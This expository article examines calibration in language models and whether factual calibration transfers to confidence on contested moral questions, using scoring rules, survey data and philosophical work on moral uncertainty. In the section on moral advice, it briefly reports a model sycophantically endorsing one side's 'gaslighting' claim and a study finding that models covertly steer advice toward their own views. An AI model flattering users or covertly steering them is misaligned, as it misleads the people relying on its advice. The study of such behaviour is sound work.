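# Factual calibration and moral confidence in language models

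## Calibration and the question of transfer

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they turn out to be right. Weather forecasting is the usual example: if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The same test works for a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model can attach a confidence to its answers, either by stating a number or through the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. If a model answers ten factual questions with 80% confidence each and eight of the answers are true, its confidence fits its record. With five true it would be overconfident, and with all ten true, underconfident. (Ten questions are far too few to conclude much, but the arithmetic is the same for ten thousand.)

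People also ask language models moral questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong or whether to report a colleague's mistake, and models answer them with varying confidence. The question of transfer is whether a model that has appropriate confidence on factual questions also has it on contested moral ones. This is hard to answer because the test just described requires knowing which answers were right, and there is no agreed answer key for moral questions.

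### Measuring calibration

The modern definition comes from work on image and text classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. In words: of all the answers given with confidence $p$, a share $p$ are right. This is a property of a collection of answers. One false answer given at 80% tells you very little, since a calibrated model produces one of those every five tries.

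Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so in practice almost no two answers have exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots this share against the average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap at 60% may come from only a few questions.

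Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin, $n$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of a bin's answers that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose one bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, of which 51 (85%) are right, and another holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 65%, of which 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that ECE depends on how the bins are drawn, and that a model can push it towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

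The Brier score does without bins. It is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions, and lower is better. An answer given at 80% adds 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Squaring looks arbitrary, but there is a reason for it. Say an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

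The last term does not depend on $p$, and the term before it is zero only when $p = q$. The best policy is therefore to report one's true probability, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The unsquared gap is not a proper scoring rule. When $q = 0.8$, the expected gap is $0.8 - 0.6p$, which is smallest at $p = 1$. A model trained to minimize it would learn to report certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

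### What calibration leaves out

Three imaginary models answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and each gets eight right. The last column, AUROC, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Model | Confidence in its answers | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
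| A | 80% on all ten | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| B | 100% on six (all right), 50% on four (two right) | 80% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.88 |
| C | 99% on eight (all right), 90% on two (both wrong) | 80% | 0.188 | 0.162 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels don't show the user which two answers to distrust. Model C ranks its answers perfectly but is 90% sure of two false ones. Their Brier scores are almost equal because the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, and each model does well on only one of these. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes the general point that a model can do badly on a proper score and still be calibrated. A claim that a model has "good confidence", moral or factual, is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which of these columns it refers to.

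In real systems, too, a more accurate model can be less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues (2017) compared a small, older image classifier with 5 layers to a newer one with 110. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. This pattern does not always hold. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found families of newer image classifiers that were both highly accurate and well calibrated. There is little public data on the calibration of language models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

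### Factual, normative and mixed questions

Every measure above requires a confidence for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right. That verdict is available, at least in principle, for factual questions, but not for normative questions, which ask what is right, wrong or good, or what someone ought to do. Philosophers have long discussed the gap between the two kinds of question. *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that David Hume thought we need reason to discover the facts of a situation, but that reason alone cannot lead us to judge something vicious. He thought the facts must also cause a feeling of approval or disapproval.

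Philosophers still disagree about what a moral judgment is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) contrasts cognitivists, who think that moral sentences can be true or false, with those non-cognitivists who take moral convictions to be attitudes such as dislike or desire. On the cognitivist view, 80% confidence that eating meat is wrong is confidence in a claim that is either true or false, even if nobody can look up which. If moral convictions are attitudes, the 80% may be closer to the strength of an attitude, and then it is unclear what being right 80% of the time would mean.

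Many of the questions people argue about are moral disputes that contain a factual one. The death penalty is the standard example. Whether executions deter murder is a question of fact, though the evidence on it is poor. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of American studies and concluded that they are uninformative about whether capital punishment lowers, raises or has no effect on the homicide rate. A model that cited these studies to support a confident answer in either direction would be overconfident about the facts. The committee did not examine the moral arguments, and it called deterrence only one of many considerations.

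How much the factual part matters depends on the moral view around it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capital Punishment* separates consequentialists, who look to the effects of executions, from retributivists, who ask what the murderer's past conduct deserves. If one is willing to treat moral confidence as a probability (a real assumption), the structure is easy to write down. Let $D$ stand for "the death penalty deters murder" and $J$ for "the death penalty is justified":

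$$P(J) = P(J \mid D)\,P(D) + P(J \mid \text{not } D)\,\bigl(1 - P(D)\bigr)$$

Suppose a consequentialist is 90% confident in $J$ if executions deter and 10% if they don't, while a retributivist is 85% and 80% confident. If $P(D)$, the probability that executions deter, is 0.5, the consequentialist's overall confidence in $J$ is 50% and the retributivist's is 82.5%. If better research raises $P(D)$ to 0.9, the consequentialist's confidence rises to 82%, but the retributivist's rises only to 84.5%. Factual calibration governs only $P(D)$ in the formula. The two conditional probabilities express the moral view, and a record of right and wrong factual answers does not bear on them directly.

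Public opinion in the United States suggests that many people reason more like the retributivist. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report a July 2026 survey of 3,554 adults in which 68% called the death penalty morally justified for a crime like murder, but only 39% thought it deters serious crime. Pew Research Center's *Views of administration of capital punishment* (2026) reports that among supporters of the death penalty in the same survey, 90% called it morally justified, but just half believed that it deters. The survey also asked about other disputed facts, including whether there is some risk of executing an innocent person (73% said yes) and whether Black people are more likely than White people to receive a death sentence for similar crimes (49% said yes, 48% no).

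Philosophers call a moral disagreement "radical" if it would survive even in ideal conditions, with the facts settled and nobody biased or careless. How much real disagreement is radical remains an open question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This matters for testing language models because, on mixed questions, some transfer from factual to moral calibration is almost automatic, since a model with a better estimate of the facts uses that estimate in its verdict. A test made up of such questions could make a model's moral confidence look well calibrated when only its factual confidence is. Testing moral confidence separately requires questions on which the facts are fixed or stipulated.

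### Three things "carrying over" could mean

On the weakest reading, transfer means only that models whose confidence is appropriate on factual questions also tend to have appropriate confidence on moral ones. This could be tested by measuring both across a number of models. Some work already compares the two domains within the same models. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), for example, measured how readily models give way to pressure on factual and on moral questions. A positive correlation would be useful to someone choosing a chatbot, but it would not explain much, because larger or more carefully trained models might be better at both for unrelated reasons.

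A stronger reading is that a single mechanism inside a model produces both its factual and its moral confidence. Evidence for this has to come from intervention. A researcher could find an internal signal that rises and falls with the model's confidence on facts, alter it, and check whether confidence on moral questions also changes. Even a shared mechanism would not guarantee that confidence is well founded in both domains. Suppose the mechanism tracks how uniformly the training text answers a question. Uniform answers about the capital of Australia are a decent sign of truth, but uniform answers about the moral status of animals may reflect what most writers happened to assume.

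Transfer can also be tested through training, by improving a model's calibration on facts, giving it no moral examples, and checking whether its moral confidence improves. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024) described existing calibration research as fact-based, and compared the spread of models' answers on moral items with the spread of human answers. Training on moral items can show that moral confidence is teachable, but showing that factual calibration transfers requires training on facts alone and testing on moral items.

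A simple calibration method shows how such spreading could happen and still go wrong. Guo and colleagues found that *temperature scaling* works surprisingly well for classifiers. The method divides the raw scores a network gives to its possible answers by a single number $T$, chosen on questions with known answers, before turning the scores into probabilities. With two options and $T = 2$, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, and 99% becomes 91%. If this $T$ was fitted on factual questions and is then applied to moral ones, it lowers the model's confidence in an overconfident verdict on euthanasia, which may be welcome. But it also lowers the model's confidence that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and it is hard to see why that should drop to 91% because the model was overconfident about facts. Guo and colleagues assume that the questions used for fitting and testing come from the same distribution,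 and transfer from facts to morals breaks that assumption. More elaborate training could run into the same problem if it teaches a general habit of sounding less sure.

So the three readings can be true or false in most combinations. Performance on factual and moral questions could be correlated only because two separate mechanisms both improve with scale. Even if both kinds of answer depend on the same underlying signal, training could change how a model words its confidence about facts without changing what drives its moral answers.

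### Asking chatbots for moral advice

The question matters in practice because people ask language models for moral guidance. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 and found that in about 6% of them, users sought guidance on what to do in their own lives. Ethics was one of nine topics and not among the four largest, but the count excludes general requests for opinions, and questions about partners or colleagues often have a moral side. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story, which is overconfident about both the facts and the blame. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which users repeatedly asked questions like "am I doing the right thing" and adopted the model's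 verdicts as their own standards.

A model's leanings can affect its advice even when it doesn't say how confident it is. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, including moral dilemmas, and reports that models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions.

It is less clear how far people follow a chatbot's moral advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations shifted the moral judgments of 53 participants, and the shift had grown two weeks later, but the researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that participants rated AI advisors as more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but made much the same donation decisions whether they had talked to an AI, a person or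 nobody. Users also don't seem to accept moral advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted advice that came with bad reasons. But they usually get no later check on moral advice, whereas someone who gets the wrong train time from a chatbot finds out at the station.

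## What could count as well-calibrated moral confidence

Suppose 60% of the people in a survey say it is wrong to tell a dying friend a comforting lie, and 40% say it isn't. Two language models side with the majority, model A with 95% confidence and model B with 60%. To score them, a researcher needs an outcome for each answer and can get one from the survey in two ways.

One way is to treat the majority's answer as the correct label. The Brier score is then $(1-0.95)^2 = 0.0025$ for model A and $(1-0.60)^2 = 0.16$ for model B. Lower is better, so A wins easily. The other way is to treat each respondent's answer as a separate outcome. Both models then match 60% of the respondents and miss the other 40%:

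$$\text{A: } 0.6 \times 0.05^2 + 0.4 \times 0.95^2 = 0.3625 \qquad \text{B: } 0.6 \times 0.40^2 + 0.4 \times 0.60^2 = 0.24$$

Now B scores better than A, and no other confidence would have scored better than B's. Over a hundred items with the same split, measured against the majority labels, A would be 5 points underconfident and B 40 points underconfident. Measured against the individual answers, A would be 35 points overconfident and B perfectly calibrated. If there is a moral truth about comforting lies and the minority is right about it, both models do badly.

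| Scored against | Model A (95%) | Model B (60%) | Best possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Individual answers | 0.3625 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Moral truth, if the minority is right | 0.9025 | 0.36 | 0% |

Calling a model overconfident on a moral question means little unless we name the *reference standard* against which its confidence is scored. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with such a standard, ranging from crowdsourced answers to expert opinion.

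### Moral truth

If moral claims can be true or false, truth is the natural standard for moral confidence, as it is for factual confidence. It is also the only standard by which everyone, including experts, could be wrong. However, nobody can look up which moral claims are true.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, a book about how to act when one doesn't know which moral view is right, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) add that fundamental moral truths are necessarily true, so one cannot directly use how often people are right to see whether they are overconfident. The main obstacle seems to be that ethics has no answer key, though, since calibration can be checked for other necessary truths. They themselves compare moral truths to the thousandth digit of π, which is necessarily a 7 or necessarily not, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should be about 10% confident that it is. Guesses about digits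 of π are easy to check for calibration because the digits are available. Standard probability theory does have a problem with such cases, since it gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, but MacAskill and colleagues accept this and don't try to solve it there.

One proposed indirect test is whether people keep the moral views they are confident in. If someone is 99% confident in utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total well-being, and abandons it a year later, they were probably overconfident. The test is reasonable but limited, because people can also change their minds for the worse, and a person who never reconsiders anything would pass.

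MacAskill and colleagues also argue that people are probably overconfident in ethics, because they are overconfident in almost every domain where anyone can check. In the psychological research they cite, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Applied to a language model that was well calibrated on facts, the same reasoning would give no grounds to suspect moral overconfidence. But it wouldn't show that the model was well calibrated in ethics either, since errors in ethics could have other sources.

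Some moral claims are so widely accepted that a researcher could treat them as known. One example is that killing an innocent adult is wrong, other things being equal. Almost anyone would say that a model only 60% sure of this is too unsure. Researchers can use such claims to catch a model that hedges on everything, but not to judge whether 95% confidence is too high on a contested question such as whether euthanasia is wrong.

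Snoswell and colleagues make the more basic objection that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct answer to score against. Disagreement alone doesn't prove this, since reasonable people also disagree about unsolved questions in history or physics, but it does mean that a benchmark's label on a contested item is somebody's opinion. Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a verdict is *reasonable*, meaning within acceptable moral bounds, which only 10 of the 69 papers did. That seems sensible for verdicts, but it doesn't score confidence. Models A and B would get the same score on the comforting lie because they give the same verdict.

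### The agreement standard

Under the *agreement standard*, confidence in a moral answer should equal the share of people who give that answer. A large practical advantage is that a survey can measure this share. The standard can also be defended on grounds of fairness. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) treats the weight of an ethical theory as a proxy for the share of people who support it, so that an AI system acting for a divided population takes account of each camp in proportion to its size.

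This is a good argument about whose values a system should act on, but a weaker one about how likely an answer is to be right. Szabo and Modgil don't rely only on how many people prefer each theory. In their main example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict reliably whether more insulin will arrive. They argue that a theory that judges acts by their consequences should therefore get less weight in this decision, even if most people prefer it.

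One might hope to defend the agreement standard by treating each person's opinion as evidence. That doesn't work either. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no moral question independently, each with a 55% chance of being right, and 60 say yes. Starting from even odds, the odds that yes is right become

$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{60-40} \approx 55 \text{ to } 1,$$

which is a probability of about 98%. If each person has only a 45% chance of being right, the same vote makes it about 2%. With ten people split 6 to 4, and the 55% chance again, the probability does come out at 60%, but that is a coincidence. Real people also pick up their moral views from one another, so a hundred opinions carry much less information than a hundred independent ones. Depending on these assumptions, a 60% majority can justify almost any confidence.

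A confidence of 60% fits a different claim, that a randomly chosen person would say the lie is wrong. A model can be perfectly calibrated about that without having any settled view on lying. Forecasting human disagreement is useful, and developers can train models to do it, but someone who asks whether they may lie to a friend is usually not asking how other people would answer.

If a survey in a slaveholding society found that 90% of respondents called slavery permissible, the agreement standard would set the appropriate confidence in that answer at 90%. It would also count an abolitionist who was 95% sure that slavery is wrong as badly overconfident, since only 10% of respondents agreed. A defender of the standard could object that the survey probably left out enslaved people, and that a fair survey would have had a different result. Surveying everyone would help in some cases, but not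 where the majority of everyone is wrong, or where those who bear the harm cannot answer surveys, as with animals and future generations.

The other standards available at the time were not much better than agreement. Aristotle defended slavery, so asking moral philosophers was no safeguard. Checking for consistency wasn't one either, because a slaveholder's opinions could be perfectly consistent. The argument from past error is mostly a reason to expect that some of today's comfortable majorities are also wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones. It therefore doesn't justify a model being 95% confident in a particular unpopular view.

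### Asking the philosophers

If the general public is an unreliable guide, perhaps moral confidence should follow the views of people who study ethics for a living. They know the arguments and the standard objections, and they have had more time to find the mistakes. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. Of those who answered the question, 82% considered first-trimester abortion permissible in the absence of special circumstances, and 13% considered it impermissible. Respondents were close to evenly divided on eating animals, with 48% accepting or leaning towards eating meat and 45% towards vegetarianism or veganism.

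Of the philosophers, 75% called capital punishment impermissible and 18% called it permissible. In the 2026 survey of American adults described earlier, 68% called it morally justified. The two questions were worded differently, but not differently enough to explain the gap. A model that was 68% confident that capital punishment is morally justified would match the American public almost exactly, but would be about 50 points too confident by the philosophers' figures.

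These numbers have several problems as a standard. They are shares of opinion that combine people who "accept" a view with those who only "lean toward" it. Only 23% of the philosophers invited took part, more than half of the respondents work in the United States, and the questions came from English-language traditions. Most respondents aren't ethicists, although this made little difference on meat, where 49% of the specialists in normative ethics favoured vegetarianism or veganism. Bourget and Chalmers also decline to say that the results are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on it.

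Training in philosophy does not seem to remove some simple biases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people from a runaway trolley means that one other person dies. The order and wording of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments no less than those of the other academics, and a forced delay for reflection did not reduce these effects. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, notes that later work has confirmed an earlier result of the same kind.

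Philosophers' susceptibility to order effects suggests that part of any 60/40 split among experts is noise, and a model that reproduced the split precisely would reproduce the noise too. It doesn't mean philosophers are worse judges than the public. Resistance to order effects is only one part of moral expertise, and knowing the arguments about abortion may still help.

### What disagreement should do to confidence

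The agreement standard turns disagreement directly into a number. Philosophers who work on *peer disagreement* ask a more careful question about how much someone should revise their view on learning that an equally informed and able person has reached the opposite conclusion.

Adam Elga thinks we should give a peer's opinion the same weight as our own. In a simple version, someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is wrong meets a peer who is 20% confident, and both move to 55%. David Christensen also thinks that disagreement should often lower confidence, but that the details of the case matter. If two diners quickly add up a restaurant bill in their heads and get different totals, each should think it quite likely that the mistake is their own. If both have checked the sum carefully several times, each has much less reason to think they made the mistake. Thomas Kelly thinks that what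 we should believe depends heavily on what the original evidence supports, so the person who weighed it correctly doesn't have to move halfway toward the other's view.

MacAskill and colleagues think that hard ethical questions are much more like the quick mental sum. There are many considerations to balance, a mistake about any of them can change the answer, and everyone has biases they can't see. They conclude that one should be "at least moderately uncertain" about contentious moral claims. This seems right, but it only counts against very high confidence, such as 99% in a view on euthanasia, and leaves most of the range below that open.

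How much Elga's view demands depends heavily on who counts as a peer. He points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so each side's own views give it reason not to regard the other as equally reliable. If that reasoning is allowed, his view demands very little in precisely the disputes where one would want guidance. If it isn't, one has to defer to people whose whole moral outlook one thinks mistaken. Another objection is that the same evidence can support more than one opinion, which would make disagreement weaker evidence that somebody has made a mistake. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 70% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

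Even full deference to peers would not amount to following the agreement standard. Suppose 60 people are each 95% confident that an act is wrong, while the other 40 lean slightly the other way, at 45%. The agreement standard gives 60%, because it counts only how many people think the act is wrong. The average of their confidences is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.75$. Surveys that ask only for a verdict don't record the confidences needed to calculate this average.

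It is also unclear who a language model's peers would be. Its training text already contains both sides of familiar disputes, so people's disagreement about abortion, for example, is hardly new evidence to the model.

### Coherence

A researcher can test whether a model's moral confidence is coherent without taking a side on the moral question. If a model is 70% confident that eating meat is wrong and, when asked separately, 50% confident that it is not wrong, its probabilities add up to 120% instead of 100%, which is incoherent whether or not eating meat is wrong.

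The Brier score makes this more precise. Compare the pair (70%, 50%) with the coherent pair (60%, 40%), adding up the squared gaps for both claims:

| | If eating meat is wrong | If it is not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair scores better in both columns. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better squared-error score however things turn out. So we can improve moral confidence in at least one way, by making it coherent, without knowing the right moral answers.

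Coherence also includes giving the same answer to equivalent questions, such as the same dilemma with the options in a different order. Of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 41% tested consistency of this broad kind. Such a test can build in a moral view, because people can disagree about which questions are equivalent. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 63% of philosophers would switch a trolley onto a side track to save five people at the cost of one. Only 22% would push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, and 56% would not, although the numbers of dead and saved are the same. People who think that only the numbers matter will call this pattern inconsistent, but people who think it matters how a person dies will not. A test that treats the two cases as equivalent therefore favours the first view.

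The bigger weakness is that coherence is too easy to satisfy. A model that is 99% confident that slavery is permissible and 1% confident that it is not would pass. Coherence is a reasonable minimum, and failing it is informative, but passing shows almost nothing about whether the model is confident in the right moral claims.

### Confidence spread over moral theories

Much of the literature on moral uncertainty starts with moral theories rather than particular acts. A person has some credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in each of several theories, and their confidence about particular acts follows from these credences. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that permits killing one person to save ten, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it, is 60% confident that the killing is permissible. Szabo and Modgil use numbers that look the same, but their 0.6 would mean that 60% of people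 back the first theory. Someone could be certain of that percentage and still be undecided about whether the killing is permissible.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the best thing to do under such uncertainty depends on the stakes as well as the credences. A theory's *choiceworthiness* for an act measures how strong the reasons for the act are according to that theory. The expected choiceworthiness of an act $A$ is the average over theories, weighted by credence:

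$$EC(A) = \sum_i C(T_i)\, CW_i(A)$$

where $C(T_i)$ is the credence in theory $T_i$ and $CW_i(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of $A$ on that theory. When the theories can be put on a common scale, they hold, one should choose the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

Their example is Susan, a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100. If Susan splits it, each gets 49. She is certain that one should add up welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare.

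| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (0.5) | It counts fully (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan should split the drug, even though on each moral view one of the other two options is slightly better. Her confidence that splitting is the right act is therefore zero. If a model given the same three options chose the split every time, a researcher who took this as a sign of high moral confidence would be completely misreading it.

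The choice also reveals very little about the underlying credences. If $c$ is Susan's credence that chimpanzee welfare counts fully, the three options have expected values of $50$, $49 + 49c$ and $100c$. Splitting is best whenever $c$ is between 1/49 and 49/51 (roughly 2% to 96%), so two models with almost opposite views on the moral status of chimpanzees could both recommend splitting.

In other cases, the exact level of credence matters a great deal. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the global poor. They roughly estimate that someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's conclusion should give, while someone below 1% may be justified in keeping the money. A model that said only "I'm not convinced by Singer" would leave out how much credence it gives his conclusion, which the user needs to know.

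The framework shows how to use moral credences and how confidence about an act should relate to confidence about theories. Apart from arguing for some humility, MacAskill and colleagues set aside how much credence each theory deserves. The common scale is a further assumption that is contested. A rights-based theory has no rule for converting a broken promise into units of welfare, and much of their book is about what to do when no such conversion exists.

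### If there are no moral facts

Everything so far has treated moral confidence as something like a probability. According to Bourget and Chalmers, 62% of philosophers accept or lean towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 26% towards anti-realism. Error theorists, about 5% in the same survey, are anti-realists who think that ordinary moral claims are all false, so on their view the calibrated confidence that torture is wrong would be 0%.

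Non-cognitivists (21%), who take moral judgments to be desires or similar attitudes, need to explain what it means to be 80% confident in such a judgment. The philosopher Michael Smith posed this challenge in 2002. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, a review of Smith's paper, lists the three ways in which Smith says a moral judgment can vary: how confident one is (certitude), how stable that confidence is under new information (robustness), and how much the thing matters (importance). A desire seems to have only strength and stability. If stability accounts for robustness and strength for importance, nothing is left to account for certitude. Certitude can't be explained by strength as well, because it varies separately from importance: someone can be nearly sure that a white lie is slightly wrong but quite unsure whether eating meat is a grave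 wrong.

Andrew Sepielli replies that moral attitudes have more structure than plain desires. Borrowing from Mark Schroeder, he takes the judgment that an act is wrong to be an attitude of *being for* blaming people for it. Certitude is how strongly one is for blaming them, and importance is how much blame one is for. Someone who is strongly for blaming people mildly when they don't pay taxes is sure that not paying is a minor wrong, while someone who is weakly for blaming people severely when they eat factory-farmed chicken suspects that eating it is a major one.

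MacAskill and colleagues object to treating moral confidence as the strength of an attitude. Probabilities have a maximum of 1, and it isn't obvious that an attitude like being for something has a maximum. People can also be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that they should maximize happiness, and it is hard to see how to compare the strength of a belief with the strength of an attitude. Finally, depression can drain someone's motivation to blame or praise without making them less sure that cruelty is wrong. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* looks for the missing structure instead in the experience of being torn between conflicting attitudes, which Spinoza compared to doubt.

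Which of these accounts succeeds may not matter much for scoring a model. Even if Sepielli is right about how moral attitudes can come in degrees, his account doesn't supply outcomes for those degrees to match. A non-cognitivist can still require coherence, since being for blaming an act conflicts with being for not blaming it, and can still compare a model with a population. To use truth as a standard, non-cognitivists would first have to justify talk of moral truth, which the leading ones hope to do.

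Smith's three dimensions are useful to realists too. If a model rates an act 9 out of 10 for wrongness, the rating could mean that the model is nearly certain the act is wrong or that it believes the act is very wrong, and only the first is moral confidence.

### Indecision that isn't ignorance

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. Most people assume that better, worse and equally good are the only possible relations between comparable things, but Chang proposes a fourth, in which they are *on a par*. A model that gives two options 50% each looks maximally uncertain about which is better, even though the options may be on a par.

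Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. If they were equally good, a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would have to taste better than the coffee, but often it doesn't. So neither drink is better, and they aren't equal either. It is hard to believe that one really does taste better to you and you just can't tell which, when you have tasted both.

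So far the drinks might be incomparable. To rule that out, Chang uses the example of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom is clearly more creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to a very bad one. Mozart is clearly comparable with the bad sculptor, because he is far more creative. If a single small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", like the "proof" that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains one removes. If Elson is right, the coffee and the tea may be incomparable, or it may be vague which is better, and in neither case would the drinker be ignorant of a fact.

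The argument is less secure for ethics than for drinks. Chang's examples of hard comparisons include comparing a duty to keep promises with a requirement not to cause unnecessary pain. Nobody has the authority over such questions that they have over their own taste, so it is easier to insist that an answer exists and we just don't know it. Chang replies that people sometimes compare two options with great care and find positive grounds for thinking that neither is better, which is different from finding no grounds either way. An appointments committee that has read everything two candidates have written may be in this position. It is an open question whether moral dilemmas are often like this.

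If options A and B are incomparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good, a forced choice between them will misrepresent a model that judges them correctly. The model should have very low confidence that A is better, equally low confidence that B is, and high confidence that neither is. If it has to pick one, it may well choose each about half the time, as would a model with no idea which is better. Slightly improving A doesn't distinguish the two models, because neither would necessarily shift much towards A. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to add "neither is better" to the list of answers and ask for a confidence in each.

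## How well calibrated models are on facts, and why

A *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, is often well calibrated on factual questions. *Post-training*, the further training that turns it into an assistant, tends to make it overconfident. Some assistants of 2026 are much better calibrated than their predecessors of a year earlier, but others are still highly overconfident.

### Why predicting text can produce calibration

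A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its training loss at each step is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after certain opening words, a share $q_i$ of the training texts continue with token $i$, and the model gives that token probability $p_i$. The average loss is

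$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i + \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is zero when every $p_i$ equals $q_i$, and positive otherwise. So the training loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. If 90% of texts continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 10% with "Sydney", a model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.33 (with natural logarithms). At 99% the loss would be 0.47, and at 70% it would be 0.44.

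Matching the frequencies of words can also make a model calibrated on facts. For example, the training text contains quiz questions with printed answers, and for some of them the model can't narrow the answer down further than "probably B". If B is the printed answer to 70% of those questions, the loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 70%. The model is then right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, provided that the printed answers are true. This condition is easy to overlook because answer sheets are mostly right, but the loss only compares the model's predictions with the text.

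Researchers observed that base models were calibrated before they could explain why in detail. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own proposed answers were true and used the probability of the reply "true" as the confidence, a measure now called P(True). According to Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks. Later researchers cite both this paper and the other standard reference, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), for the finding that training on human feedback harms calibration on multiple-choice questions.

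### From words to meanings

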